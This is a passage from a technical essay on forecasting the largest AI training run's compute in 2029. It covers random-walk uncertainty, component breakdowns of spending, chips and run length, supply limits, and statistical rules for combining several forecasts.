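In practice the forecaster has to estimate K from the same m changes, which may by chance have varied unusually little. Student's t distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom corrects for this. It has heavier tails than the normal distribution, so a 90% interval extends 1.76 standard deviations each way for m = 15 and 2.13 for m = 5, compared with 1.645 when K is known.

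For example, with K = 0.18, m = 15 and h = 4, the bracket is 4 + 16/15 = 5.07, and the standard deviation is 0.18 × √5.07 = 0.41 orders of magnitude. Multiplying by 1.76 gives a 90% band of ±0.71, or a factor of about five either way. If the largest run grows 5x a year from Grok 4, the median for July 2029 is 10^29.5 FLOP and the band runs from 6×10^28 to 1.6×10^30. This band is twice as wide on the logarithmic scale as the one from the slope interval alone.

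The value of m should match the window that produced the growth rate. The 5x estimate covers the years since 2020, so relying only on those years gives about five yearly changes up to Grok 4. With m = 5, the standard deviation rises to 0.48 and the 90% band widens to ±1.03. The narrower band is defensible only if growth since 2010 is also relevant. The similar top-10 growth rate over that longer period, 5.3x, gives some support for this.

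Even the 15-year version gives a slowdown little probability. Growth of 2.5x a year would bring the July 2029 record to 2×10^28 FLOP, and this version puts the chance of a lower record at about one in 200. The model assumes a constant drift, so the formula covers error in estimating that drift but not changes in it.

### How the formula did on other technologies

Training compute has too short a history to test the formula, so the best evidence comes from other technologies. Farmer and Lafond collected yearly costs or prices for 66 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, industrial chemicals and beer, and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. For each one, they estimated the drift and K at every possible past year from the previous five changes, then forecast every later year in the record. This gave 8,212 forecasts, of which 6,391 were for no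 more than 20 years ahead.

Dividing each error by the estimated K and by √(h + h²/m) should put all the technologies and horizons on the same scale, and the divided errors should follow the Student distribution. Ordinary significance tests would not work because the thousands of forecasts from 53 series overlap heavily. Farmer and Lafond therefore simulated many artificial datasets of the same size and shape, made the same forecasts on them, and compared the resulting errors with the real ones.

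The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but they were too large. The average squared error was about twice the predicted one. Farmer and Lafond traced the gap to autocorrelation, meaning that a year of unusually fast progress tends to precede another. They extended the model so that each yearly change includes a fraction θ of the previous year's shock. The error variance becomes

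K² × [−2θ + (1 + 2θ(m−1)/m + θ²) × (h + h²/m)] / (1 + θ²)

which reduces to the earlier formula when θ is zero. A value of θ = 0.63, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.45 between neighbouring changes, matched the errors well at almost all horizons, and the distribution of the errors was consistent with the Student curve. In the training-compute example, θ = 0.63 raises the standard deviation from 0.41 to 0.52 and the 90% band from ±0.71 to ±0.92.

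The evidence for that value of θ is weaker than the match suggests, because Farmer and Lafond chose it to fit the same errors. When they estimated θ directly from the individual series, the average was only about 0.25, which would give a band of ±0.83. The fitted value may be higher because it also absorbs errors from changes in the drift, since the data contain several clear breaks in trend. A forecaster who uses θ = 0.63 and adds a separate allowance for breaks may count some of the same error twice.

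In the same test, errors kept shrinking as Farmer and Lafond lengthened the window from 4 to 16 years, which favours using all the data when growth has been reasonably steady. The random walk also gave more accurate forecasts on average than a regression on time, especially at short horizons. The follow-up paper *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that forecasts based on cumulative production usually missed in the same direction as forecasts based on time, and by a similar amount, so using cumulative production instead of time does not remove most of the error.

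There are two reasons to expect larger errors for training compute. Farmer and Lafond selected the technologies using their full records, so the test leaves out cases such as nuclear power, where costs rose. They also tested costs, whereas training compute is more like a production figure because it depends on how much companies choose to spend. Their exploratory work suggested that production is more likely than cost to depart systematically from exponential growth. They note that a 1980 forecast of nuclear power based on production data would have been far too optimistic.

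The example's K of 0.18 orders of magnitude may also be too low. In Farmer and Lafond's data, technologies that improved faster had more erratic yearly changes. Extending their two fitted relationships to growth of 5x a year gives a K of 0.31 or 0.54. This is a long extrapolation, because the fastest technology in the sample, DNA sequencing, improved by only 2.3x a year. But even the lower figure would widen the four-year band to ±1.2 orders of magnitude.

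### The record moves in jumps

The random walk lets compute rise or fall a little each year, but the record for the largest run can't fall. It stays flat until a larger run breaks it, then jumps. *Record statistics of a strongly correlated time series* (2017) describes this pattern as a staircase.

The flat stretches can be long. Lyzhov (2021), in *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, found about ten doublings in the compute of the largest run between 2015 and 2018, and less than one between 2018 and 2021. With a drift of 0.70 orders of magnitude a year and K = 0.18, the expected rise over three years is 2.1 orders of magnitude, with a standard deviation of 0.31. The rise of 3.0 in the first period is almost three standard deviations above that, and the rise of at most 0.3 in the second is almost six below. Although the AlphaGo models cause much of the contrast,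 a K of 0.18 suits a smoother series, such as the average of the top 10, much better than it suits the record.

Part of the extra variation comes from the timing of new records. Suppose the trend is 5x a year and a new record arrives every 18 months, so each jump is 1.05 orders of magnitude. The series is on its trend on the day of a new record and more than a factor of ten below it just before the next one. A forecaster who doesn't know where July 2029 will fall in this cycle faces an additional standard deviation of 0.30 orders of magnitude, and should expect the record to be about 0.5 orders of magnitude below the line through the tops of the steps.

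Timing also affects the correlation between yearly changes. A flat year often precedes a jump, which makes the correlation negative, but investment booms that last several years make it positive. In the earlier example, θ = −0.3 would cut the standard deviation from 0.41 to 0.31. The record is too short to show which effect is stronger, so it would be risky to narrow the band by assuming a negative correlation.

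Sevilla and colleagues warn against fitting a line only to the models that set records, because outliers are likely to dominate the fit. A very large run sets a record and keeps later, smaller models from setting one. When they dropped the two AlphaGo models, the number of record-setters after 2016 rose from seven to nine, and the doubling time fell from 8.5 to 7.5 months.

*Record statistics and persistence for a random walk with a drift* (2012) shows that, for a random walk with drift, the longest-lasting records follow a different pattern from typical ones. A much longer than average wait for a new record is therefore weaker evidence that the trend has stopped than the average alone would suggest, particularly if the forecaster noticed the wait because it was long.

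A better approach is to estimate the growth rate from the top 5 or top 10 and then convert the result into a forecast of the record. In Epoch AI's mid-2025 list, the record was 0.86 orders of magnitude above the top-10 average. If that gap stayed the same and the average grew 5.3x a year, the record would also grow 5.3x a year, rising from Grok 4's level to 3.9×10^29 FLOP after four years. The gap is uncertain, since a single run can change it by half an order of magnitude or more.

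Simulation can handle the gap and the jumps together. Each simulation draws a path for the underlying trend from the random walk, places future releases at random dates along it, and gives each release a size scattered around the trend. The outcome is the largest training run released by July 2029, and repeating this several thousand times gives a full distribution. Existing runs are counted, so no outcome can fall below today's record. The chance of a long flat stretch follows from the assumed number of releases and their scatter.

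## Forecasting spending, chips and run length separately

A random walk extends past growth without modeling what makes training runs larger. A larger run needs more money, better chips, fuller use of those chips or more time. A forecaster who projects each of these separately can work out which are likely to slow down, and by how much.

### The component formula

Training compute is the product of four quantities:

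training compute = hardware spending × performance per dollar × utilisation × run length

Hardware spending is the purchase price of the training cluster. Performance per dollar is the peak number of operations per second that one dollar of hardware provides. Run length is measured in seconds. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so growth rates in orders of magnitude per year can be added.

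xAI's Grok-3 shows the arithmetic. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) puts the cost of its cluster at $4 billion and the price of an H100 chip, with its share of servers and networking, at $24,000 to $48,000. At $34,000 a chip and 10^15 operations per second, each dollar buys 2.9×10^10 operations per second. With 40% utilisation and a run of 100 days, the logarithms are 9.60 + 10.47 − 0.40 + 6.94 = 26.61, or 4.1×10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI's own estimate for Grok-3 is 4.6×10^26. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, since Epoch AI chose 100 days partly because Grok-3 took about that long.

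The components' growth rates do not always multiply to the observed trend in training compute. In one analysis, Epoch AI found that chip speed had risen 1.41x a year, the number of chips 1.69x and training time 1.53x. The product is 3.6x, but training compute in the same data grew 4.2x a year. The gap arises because the data for each component cover a different set of models. For models with all three figures, the product grew 4.3x a year. Over four years, the difference between 3.6x and 4.2x compounds to a factor of 1.7, so a component forecast can be well off because of the historical data alone.

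### Components that move together

If the forecaster is unsure about each component, the variance of log compute is

variance = Σ σᵢ² + 2 × Σ ρᵢⱼ σᵢ σⱼ

where σᵢ is the standard deviation of component i on the logarithmic scale, ρᵢⱼ is the correlation between the errors in components i and j, and the second sum runs over all pairs. Suppose the four-year standard deviations are 0.5 for spending, 0.2 for performance per dollar and 0.15 for run length, with utilisation fixed. If the errors are independent, the total is 0.56, and the 90% band runs from bottom to top over a factor of about 70. A correlation of +0.5 between spending and performance per dollar widens that to a factor of about 130, and −0.5 narrows it to about 33.

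There are reasons to expect either a positive or a negative correlation. Epoch AI notes that high investment could put more effort into improving chips, which would make the correlation positive, but it does not model this or any other interaction between the inputs. On the other hand, a rush for chips raises their price, so each dollar buys less. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that rental prices per chip-hour had risen by about 30% so far that year, most likely because of buying by Anthropic and OpenAI. Faster chip progress may also shorten runs, because developers have more to gain by waiting for the next generation.

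The way analysts estimate the trends creates a less obvious correlation between them. Epoch AI calculated its historical spending trend by removing growth in performance per dollar and in run length from growth in training compute, rather than by fitting the trend to costs. If it overestimated chip progress, it therefore underestimated spending growth by the same amount, and the two errors cancel when a forecaster adds the components again. Treating the errors as independent would make the band too wide. For the same reason, the breakdown gives no new evidence about past growth, so it helps only when the forecaster has a reason to expect one component to change.

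### Three scenarios for spending in 2030

Epoch AI used this formula in May 2025 to project each year's largest run, as a first step towards counting models above various thresholds. In its median case, performance per dollar improves 1.3x a year. Run length starts at 100 days and grows about 13% a year at first. The 10th percentile for run length stays at 100 days, while the 90th percentile levels off after 2030 at about nine months.

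Epoch AI wrote three scenarios for spending instead of a distribution. In the conservative one, developers finish the clusters already under construction and then stop building larger ones because AI progress disappoints. In the aggressive one, investors expect AI to automate much of the economy soon. The table shows what each scenario implies for the running example, assuming spending grows evenly from $3 billion at the start of 2025 and compute grows from Grok 4's level.

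| Scenario | Cost of largest cluster in 2030 | Spending growth per year | Compute growth per year | Largest run in July 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | 1.6x | 2.3x | 1.5×10^28 FLOP |
| Median | $200 billion | 2.3x | 3.4x | 6.8×10^28 FLOP |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | 3.2x | 4.7x | 2.4×10^29 FLOP |

Epoch AI describes its median scenario as a continuation of the historical trend, with spending growing about 3x a year and training compute 4.6x. But the scenario's spending rises from $3 billion to $200 billion in five years, whereas 3x annual growth would bring it to $730 billion. Even the aggressive scenario ends slightly below the 3.1×10^29 FLOP projected by extending 5x annual growth in compute.

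Each scenario has an 80% band, but the bands cover only performance per dollar, run length and how compute is divided among models. Spending varies between scenarios but is fixed within each one, even though Epoch AI considers it by far the most uncertain input to the largest run. It estimates that chips and training time are uncertain by a factor of 3 to 10 and spending in 2030 by a factor of about 300, but the final scenarios span a factor of only 33.

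Combining these three bands into one calibrated band requires a probability for each scenario, which Epoch AI does not give. For example, the chance that the largest run ends up below the middle of the conservative scenario is roughly 5% if that scenario has a probability of 10%, and roughly 20% if it has a probability of 40%. Without these probabilities, the coverage of a single band stretching from the bottom of the conservative scenario to the top of the aggressive one is also unknown.

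The nearest thing to a distribution for spending is a set of forecasts from 13 Epoch AI staff members. In March 2025, each gave a median and 10th and 90th percentiles for spending on the largest run in 2028, and Epoch AI chose paths that roughly matched the average. The forecasts were a useful check on the scenarios, but 13 colleagues who work from the same database are likely to be wrong in the same direction.

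Epoch AI also checked the draft scenarios against electricity supply. It added up the compute of all projected models, which in the median scenario was about five times that of the largest run, and calculated how many of the best available chips this would take and how much power they would draw. The totals for 2030 were too high, so Epoch AI took about a third off the median scenario's original $300 billion and halved the aggressive scenario's $2 trillion. After the cuts, training would need about 50 GW in the median scenario and 700 GW in the aggressive one. Epoch AI expected all AI data centres together to have around 100 GW, so the aggressive scenario still depends on a far larger build-out than it expects. Epoch AI's back-test does not test these spending inputs, because it extrapolated training compute directly.

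### If training runs stop getting longer

Longer runs have provided about a third of past growth in training compute, but developers have an economic reason to stop lengthening them. Suppose a developer wants the best model on a fixed release date. Starting L years before that date gives L years of computing, but with chips and algorithms that are worse than those available at release by a factor of e^(rL), where r is their combined rate of improvement. Useful compute is then proportional to L × e^(−rL), which is largest when L = 1/r. If algorithms improve 3x a year and chips 1.35x, r is ln 3 + ln 1.35 = 1.40, and the best run length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months.

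Epoch AI's central estimate is the same, with a 90% interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. The interval is wide mainly because algorithms might be improving by 2x to 6x a year. With runs lengthening by 1.4x a year, Epoch AI expects them to reach the limit in May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. Developers could therefore have already stopped lengthening their runs, or they could keep lengthening them for the whole period of the running example.

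Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* estimates how fast training compute would grow if training runs stopped getting longer. For 19 frontier language models with known training times, it divided compute by time to calculate what the same hardware could have done in one year. This fixed-length series grew 3.2x a year, with a 90% interval of 2.3x to 4.3x, while actual training compute grew 4.8x a year. Four years of growth at 3.2x from Grok 4 gives 5.2×10^28 FLOP in July 2029. The ends of the interval give 1.4×10^28 and 1.7×10^29 FLOP, already a twelvefold range.

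The interval may still be too narrow. In the same analysis, Epoch AI says the computing power behind frontier runs is growing about 2.4x a year, in line with the earlier trends in chip speed and chip numbers (1.41 × 1.69). At 2.4x, the July 2029 figure falls to 1.7×10^28, a third of what it is at 3.2x.

The forecast also depends on when growth slows. If compute grows 5x a year until May 2027 and 3.2x a year after that, the July 2029 figure is 1.2×10^29 FLOP, more than twice the figure for an immediate slowdown. We would use 3.2x for the whole period only as one of the forecasts we combine, since it assumes that runs stopped getting longer with Grok 4.

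### If the largest run keeps its share of new chips

Chip supply implies a still slower rate. If the largest run always uses the same fraction of newly sold computing power, for the same length of time and at the same utilisation, its compute can grow only as fast as those sales. Epoch AI finds that they have grown 2.5x a year since 2024, which gives a largest run of 2.0×10^28 FLOP in July 2029.

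This rate also depends on the starting date. An earlier estimate by Epoch AI, which covered sales since 2022, was 3.3x a year, with a 90% interval of 2.7x to 4.1x. The difference comes mostly from the surge of 2023, when buyers rushed to get Nvidia's new H100 after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. At 3.3x, the forecast for July 2029 is three times as high. The recent rate seems the better guide because the surge was a one-off, but that rate could be slightly low. Nvidia had not yet recorded any sales of its next-generation chips, and Epoch AI thinks the apparent further slowdown within the period might be a lull between generations.

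The assumption of a constant share is more doubtful than the growth rate. If Grok 4's 246 million chip-hours were spread over 100 days, the run used about 100,000 H100s. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips with the computing power of 12 to 16 million H100s were operating worldwide at the end of 2025. The largest known run therefore used around 1% of that capacity, so the share used by the largest run could still rise a lot.

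Training compute also has room to rise within a single company. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. At 40% utilisation, these could perform 2×10^28 operations in a year, about forty times Grok 4's training compute. Even with most of that capacity in other uses, one run could be several times larger than Grok 4's.

The leading companies are also taking a growing share of the world's chips. OpenAI and Anthropic together held perhaps 15% to 20% of operating capacity at the end of 2025. In Epoch AI's illustration, two companies start with 20% of the world's capacity and grow 4x a year while the world total grows 3x, so their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% in five. After that they can grow only as fast as the world total. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that spending on compute was growing 4x a year at Anthropic and 3x at OpenAI,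 which suggests that their combined share has kept growing. A slowdown to 2.5x a year is therefore more likely to happen around 2029 or later than to happen now, unless developers choose to put a smaller share of their chips into training.

### Forecasts that start from total compute

Kumar and Manning let these shares vary. They start with all the compute used for AI and multiply it by the share that goes to training released models, which they set at 40% in 2025 and 2026 and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They then multiply by the largest model's share of that year's training compute. Historically, this share was mostly between 10% and 50%. They sample it from a lognormal distribution centred between 5% and 50%, with a standard deviation of a quarter of an order of magnitude.

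The weak point in Kumar and Manning's forecast is the growth rate of total compute, 4.1x a year, which is a weighted average of two rates. The lower rate, 3.4x, combines 1.35x growth in the number of chips, 1.65x in chip efficiency and 1.5x in the share of chips that AI developers use. Kumar and Manning add random noise to the average with a standard deviation of only 0.5. This puts the historical rate of 6.3x more than four standard deviations from the centre, so it almost never continues in their simulations.

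This makes their upper limit low. Even at the 95th percentile, their forecast has no model above 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2028. Growth of 5x a year from Grok 4 would pass that level in late 2028, so their band gives the simplest extrapolation at most about a 5% chance. Slower growth may well be more likely, but the two sources disagree too much to justify so much confidence in it.

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) try to predict how a compute slowdown would affect the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. They base this on OpenAI's spending on research compute, which they reconstruct for 2018 to 2025 from tax filings and Epoch AI data, and extend to 2030 with OpenAI's own spending forecasts, as reported in the press. To convert dollars into FLOP, they assume that compute per dollar keeps improving at its 2018 to 2025 rate.

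On this path, compute grows at close to its historical rate until about 2028 and then more slowly. The slowdown would have little effect by July 2029, because it would have lasted only about a year and a half. A company's budget is good evidence about the next year or two, because it has already signed many of the contracts for that period. It is weaker evidence about 2029, since OpenAI can spend the money only if revenue and investors provide it. Whitfill and colleagues call their scenario mainly illustrative. They give a single path for all research compute, so a forecaster would have to add uncertainty about both the budget and the share that goes to the largest run.

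### Physical and economic limits

Chips, power and money limit the size of the largest run, but the exact limits are unknown. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (2024) estimated how large a run each bottleneck would allow. It assumed that a run could last two to nine months and that a company could obtain 10% to 40% of the existing supply of chips or data-centre power.

The same assumptions can be applied to newer data. If 16 million H100-equivalents were operating at the end of 2025 and the total grows 2.5x a year, there will be 250 million at the end of 2028. At 40% utilisation, a company using 10% of them for two months could perform 5×10^28 operations, and one using 40% of them for nine months could perform 9.5×10^29. The limit is therefore uncertain by a factor of 18, even with growth in the chip supply held fixed. If the total grew 3x a year instead, both ends of the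 range would be 1.7 times higher.

Growth of 5x a year leads to 3.1×10^29 FLOP, inside that range. A nine-month run of this size would need about 33 million H100-equivalents, or 13% of the world total. A 100-day run would need 36%. On these figures, the projection is physically possible only if one company gets a very large share of the world's chips and uses most of them for a single model.

No planned site comes close to 33 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing power in one data centre has grown 3.3x a year since August 2024, doubling every seven months. The largest site it expected by January 2028, Meta's Hyperion, would have 3.7 million H100-equivalents. That is growth of only 2.2x a year from the largest site expected in July 2026. But the list of future sites is incomplete, and developers can train across several sites at once, as they did for GPT-4.5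 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Power looks less restrictive than chips in this example. The largest data centre in a recent Epoch AI summary has about 700,000 H100-equivalents and draws 1.1 GW. At that efficiency, 33 million H100-equivalents would need 52 GW. If the computing power per watt of the largest sites keeps improving by about 1.4x a year, they would need around 25 GW by late 2028, a quarter of the 100 GW that Epoch AI expected for all AI data centres in 2030. That is a lot of power for a single run, but developers could spread it over many sites.

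Moving data between chips may be a tighter limit. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimates that runs of up to three months become inefficient above 2×10^28 FLOP with present technology. The same cluster could do 6×10^28 FLOP in nine months, but that is only a fifth of the 5x projection. Better networks and training methods would raise this limit, so it is a reason to doubt the highest projections, not a ceiling for 2029.

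The economic limits are just as uncertain. Worldwide capital spending on AI was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026. Epoch AI calculates that once the leading companies can no longer gain share, that spending would have to more than double every year to sustain growth of 4x a year. Construction may also take longer as projects get bigger. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives a guess of about one extra year for each tenfold increase in scale, which would delay a trillion-dollar cluster from around 2030 to around 2035. This applies mainly to a company's total stock of chips, and training runs could keep growing faster than the stock for a while.

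### The smaller of demand and supply

A limit changes the shape of the forecast as well as its centre. The largest run is the smaller of two quantities: the compute that a developer would like to use (demand) and the most that it could obtain (supply). If the two are independent, the probability that the run exceeds x is

P(run > x) = P(demand > x) × P(supply > x)

The demand forecast for July 2029 uses the 5x trend from Grok 4, with a median of 29.50 on the logarithmic scale and the random walk's standard deviation of 0.41. The supply forecast is centered on the middle of the updated range, 29.35. If that range, from 5×10^28 to 9.5×10^29, is an 80% interval, the standard deviation is about 0.5. The table compares this case with one in which the forecaster knows the limit much better. All the demand and supply distributions are normal.

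| | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand alone | 28.83 | 29.50 | 30.17 |
| With a well-known limit (standard deviation 0.15) | 28.82 | 29.27 | 29.54 |
| With an uncertain limit (standard deviation 0.5) | 28.49 | 29.18 | 29.77 |

The precisely known limit removes the top of the distribution and leaves the bottom unchanged. The lower half of the band is 0.45 orders of magnitude wide and the upper half 0.27, so the forecast is skewed downward. The uncertain limit lowers the median further, to about 1.5×10^29 FLOP, half the median for demand alone. It also lowers the 5th percentile, because supply might be small. Cutting the distribution off at 10^29.35 FLOP would miss that possibility and rule out higher values that have a real chance of occurring.

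Demand and supply are probably correlated, because an investment boom makes developers want larger runs and also pays for more chip factories and power plants. A correlation of 0.5 raises the mean in the uncertain case from 29.16 to 29.23, a small change compared with the width of the band.

Double counting is a larger concern. Developers could never use more chips than they could get, so past training compute was already the smaller of demand and supply. Applying a supply limit to a trend fitted to that compute may lower the forecast twice for the same shortage. The adjustment is justified to the extent that supply will hold back growth more in 2029 than it did in the past. The slower growth of chip sales since 2023 is some evidence that it will. Estimating demand from spending plans would avoid part of the problem, although those plans also reflect what companies expect to be able to buy.

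## Rules for combining several forecasts

Three of the extrapolations so far put the July 2029 record at 10^29.5 FLOP (growing 5x a year), 10^28.7 (3.2x a year, if runs stop getting longer) and 10^28.3 (2.5x a year, if the largest run keeps its share of new chips). A forecaster who wants a single distribution has to combine them. Given the same inputs, common rules for doing so produce 80% bands whose top is anywhere from 4 to 48 times their bottom.

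In the example below, each of the three forecasts is a normal distribution on the logarithmic scale with a standard deviation of 0.4, close to the random walk's 0.41. We assume equal spreads and weights so that the results differ only because of the combination rule.

### Four rules

The linear pool averages probabilities:

F(x) = Σ wᵢ × Fᵢ(x)

Fᵢ(x) is the probability that member i gives to an outcome at or below x, and the weights wᵢ add up to 1. To draw a value from the pool, a computer picks member i with probability wᵢ and then draws from that member's distribution. The pool therefore suits a forecaster who thinks one of the members is right but doesn't know which. *Multi‐Model Ensembles in Infectious Disease and Public Health* (Shandross, Howerton and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes a pool's members as alternative predictions of the future, each with probability wᵢ of being the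 true one.

Quantile averaging instead averages the members' values at each probability level:

Q(p) = Σ wᵢ × Qᵢ(p)

Qᵢ(p) is member i's quantile at level p, so the combined 90th percentile is the average of the three 90th percentiles. This rule is based on the belief that each member is a noisy estimate of one correct distribution, so the differences between members are errors that averaging cancels. If all the members are normal, the combined distribution is also normal, with the average of their means and the average of their standard deviations.

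The median of quantiles takes the members' middle value at each quantile level instead of their average. With unequal weights, it takes the smallest value such that the members at or below that value hold at least half the total weight. This rule also assumes that the members are estimates of the same distribution, but allows that a few may be badly wrong.

Precision weighting treats the members as separate measurements of the same number, with independent errors. Each gets a weight in proportion to its precision, which is 1 divided by its variance:

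μ = Σ (μᵢ/σᵢ²) / Σ (1/σᵢ²)

1/σ² = Σ (1/σᵢ²)

Here μᵢ and σᵢ are the mean and standard deviation of member i. Precisions add, so every extra member narrows the band. Three members, each with a standard deviation of 0.4, give a combined standard deviation of 0.4/√3, or 0.23. Twelve such members would give an 80% band whose upper end is only twice its lower end, which is believable only if their errors are independent.

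| Rule | 80% band (log10 FLOP) | Top divided by bottom | Chance of exceeding 10^29.5 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision weighting | 28.5 to 29.1 | 4 | 0.2% |
| Quantile averaging | 28.3 to 29.3 | 11 | 5% |
| Median of quantiles | 28.2 to 29.2 | 11 | 2% |
| Linear pool | 28.0 to 29.7 | 48 | 17% |

One of the three forecasts gives a 50% chance of exceeding 10^29.5 FLOP. Pooling keeps a third of that probability, about 17%. Precision weighting reduces it to 0.2%, even though no one has offered evidence against the 5x trend.

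The pool is wider because its variance has two parts:

pool variance = Σ wᵢσᵢ² + Σ wᵢ(μᵢ − μ)²

The first part is the average variance within the members, 0.4² = 0.16. The second is the variance between their means, which are 0.67 above, 0.13 below and 0.53 below their average of 28.83, giving 0.25. The total variance is 0.41, about three-fifths of it from disagreement between the members, and the standard deviation is 0.64. Quantile averaging includes only the 0.16, so its band would be equally wide if the three means were identical or a factor of a thousand apart. The same is true of the band from precision weighting.

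Quantile averaging also depends on the scale. If the forecaster averaged the members' percentiles in FLOP instead of logarithms, the band would rise to 28.6–29.6, because the largest number dominates each average. The linear pool and the median of three members give the same answer on either scale.

### Alternative futures or noisy readings

Nobody can yet check which rule works best for training compute in 2029. Howerton, Runge and colleagues (2023) faced the same difficulty with long-range epidemic projections. In *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty*, they recommend pooling the forecasts when their differences reflect real uncertainty about the future, which the pool keeps, and averaging their quantiles when the differences resemble sampling error, which averaging removes.

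They tested this advice on simulated outbreaks in a population of 1,000. Four models assumed different transmission rates. In one version, two of them also assumed that immunity wears off, while the other two assumed that it lasts. The total number of cases was then likely to be either 500 to 1,000, if the disease died out after one wave, or 1,500 to 2,000, if it kept circulating. Quantile averaging moved the upper peak to between 1,000 and 1,500, where few outcomes fell. The linear pool scored better for 84% of the simulated outcomes.

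For the peak number of weekly cases, waning immunity made little difference, and the models differed mainly in their transmission rates. Quantile averaging did better on this measure, but for only 54% of outcomes. That share rose to 71% when the true transmission rate was the average of the models' rates, as quantile averaging assumes.

In the compute example, choosing quantile averaging by mistake is worse than choosing the pool by mistake. If one of the three member forecasts is right, and each is equally likely to be the right one, the pool's 80% band contains the outcome 80% of the time, compared with 53% for quantile averaging and 31% for precision weighting. If the quantile average is the correct distribution, the pool's 80% band contains the outcome 96% of the time. This excess coverage still matters because overstating the chance of extreme events can lead to more drastic action than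 necessary, as Howerton and colleagues point out.

The 5x and 2.5x forecasts look more like alternative futures than noisy estimates of the same one. Which is closer depends on whether developers keep increasing the share of the world's chips they put into their largest runs, and there is no particular reason to expect an outcome halfway between. Other differences are closer to noise, such as those between Sevilla and Roldán's fits to slightly different subsets of one database, which mostly measure the same past growth. Howerton and colleagues suggest that the forecasts being combined may fall into groups that need different rules. For compute, this would mean first averaging the quantiles of similar trend fits, then pooling the result with the forecasts based on chips and run length.

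A forecaster can also make this choice without noticing. When Kumar and Manning averaged their two growth rates for total compute, they treated them as noisy estimates of a single rate. A linear pool with the same three-to-one weights would have kept a one-in-four chance of growth near the higher rate, 6.3x a year.

### Why pooling calibrated forecasts makes the band too wide

The main theoretical objection to the linear pool is that linearly combining well-calibrated distributions can only reduce calibration, as Hora (2004) proved in *Probability Judgments for Continuous Quantities*. Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Combining Predictive Distributions*, extended the result to any number of distributions and showed that the combined distribution is always too spread out.

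The proof starts with a calibrated member forecast. Outcomes land at quantile levels spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the levels have a variance of 1/12. An outcome's level in the pool is the weighted average of its levels in the members. Unless the members' levels are perfectly correlated, this average varies less than they do, so its variance is below 1/12. Outcomes therefore land too often near the middle of the pool and too rarely in its tails. The theorem requires positive weights and calibrated members that sometimes differ.

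To see the size of the effect, suppose an outcome is the sum of three independent parts, each with mean 0 and variance 1. One forecaster knows the first part, another knows the second, and nobody knows the third. Each issues a normal distribution centred on the part they know, with variance 2 for the two parts they don't know, and both are calibrated. The average of their two means has an error variance of only 1.5, because it captures half of each known part. But the linear pool has an average variance of 2.5, with 2 from the variance of each forecast and 0.5 from the difference between their means.

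The gap between 2.5 and 1.5 is twice the disagreement of 0.5. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (Krüger, 2024) shows that this holds in general for members whose stated uncertainty matches their actual error on average. Disagreement counts twice because it both widens the pool and makes the pool's actual error smaller than the members' errors.

Quantile averaging does better in this example, with a variance of 2, but its forecast is still too wide. *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler, 2013) proves that the two rules give the same mean, but averaging quantiles always gives the lower variance. Krüger adds that the quantile average of realistic forecasts remains underconfident. Precision weighting gives a variance of 1, which is too low because both forecasters miss the third part, so their errors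 are not independent.

None of these rules produces the best forecast, which adds the two known parts and has a variance of 1. Gneiting and Ranjan note that, ideally, one would combine the information behind the forecasts rather than the forecasts themselves. This is often possible for training compute because most of the data are public. A forecaster who learns that a chip forecast uses newer sales figures can add those figures to the other forecasts.

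*Robust Aggregation of Quantile Statistics* (Song, Wang and Kong, 2026) gives an extreme example of information loss, in which two experts each see one random digit, 0 or 1, and the outcome depends on whether the digits match. Each expert reports even odds, although together they know the answer. The paper also shows that, without restrictions on how experts' information overlaps, no rule for turning their intervals or medians into a point forecast has a better worst case than always predicting the middle of the possible range.

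Song and colleagues then assume that each additional expert adds no more information than the one before. Even so, reported intervals improve the worst case only if their stated coverage is below 1/√n for n experts, or 58% for three. The usual 80% bands are too wide to help, but medians always improve the worst case. This is a good reason to ask for each member's median, and preferably its whole distribution. Published 80% bands can still be useful, since the result is about worst cases and point forecasts.

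### When the members are overconfident

Pooling calibrated forecasts produces a band that is too wide, but the extra width helps when the individual forecasts are too narrow. These theorems therefore don't imply that narrower bands are better in general. The next table repeats the three-part example with forecasters who state half the correct standard deviation, and shows how often each 80% band contains the outcome.

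| Rule | Members calibrated | Members' bands half the correct width |
|---|---|---|
| One member alone | 80% | 48% |
| Precision weighting | 70% | 40% |
| Quantile averaging | 86% | 54% |
| Linear pool | 89% | 67% |

The pool comes closest to 80% when its members are overconfident, although it still falls short. Gneiting and Ranjan prove that a pool is never less dispersed than its least dispersed member, and they think this helps explain why pooling has worked so well in practice, where members are often too narrow. Hora also found, using data on experts in a large risk study, that equally weighted pools of overconfident experts were better calibrated than the experts themselves. In data from training exercises, calibration improved quickly as the pool grew to five or six experts and only modestly after that.

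Forecasts of training compute are probably overconfident. The 0.4 used here is roughly what the simple random walk gives, and that formula's uncertainty bands were too narrow in Farmer and Lafond's test. Each forecast in the example also depends on one growth rate holding for four years.

However, there is good evidence for averaging quantiles. Lichtendahl and colleagues compared it with the linear pool on forecasts of output growth and inflation from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a panel of economists. Averaging quantiles performed better whether the pool was underconfident or overconfident. It produces a sharper distribution, which can still outperform an overconfident pool if its shape is better. We give this result less weight for compute because economists forecasting the same year's inflation probably disagree less about the underlying process than people who forecast 2.5x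 and 5x growth.

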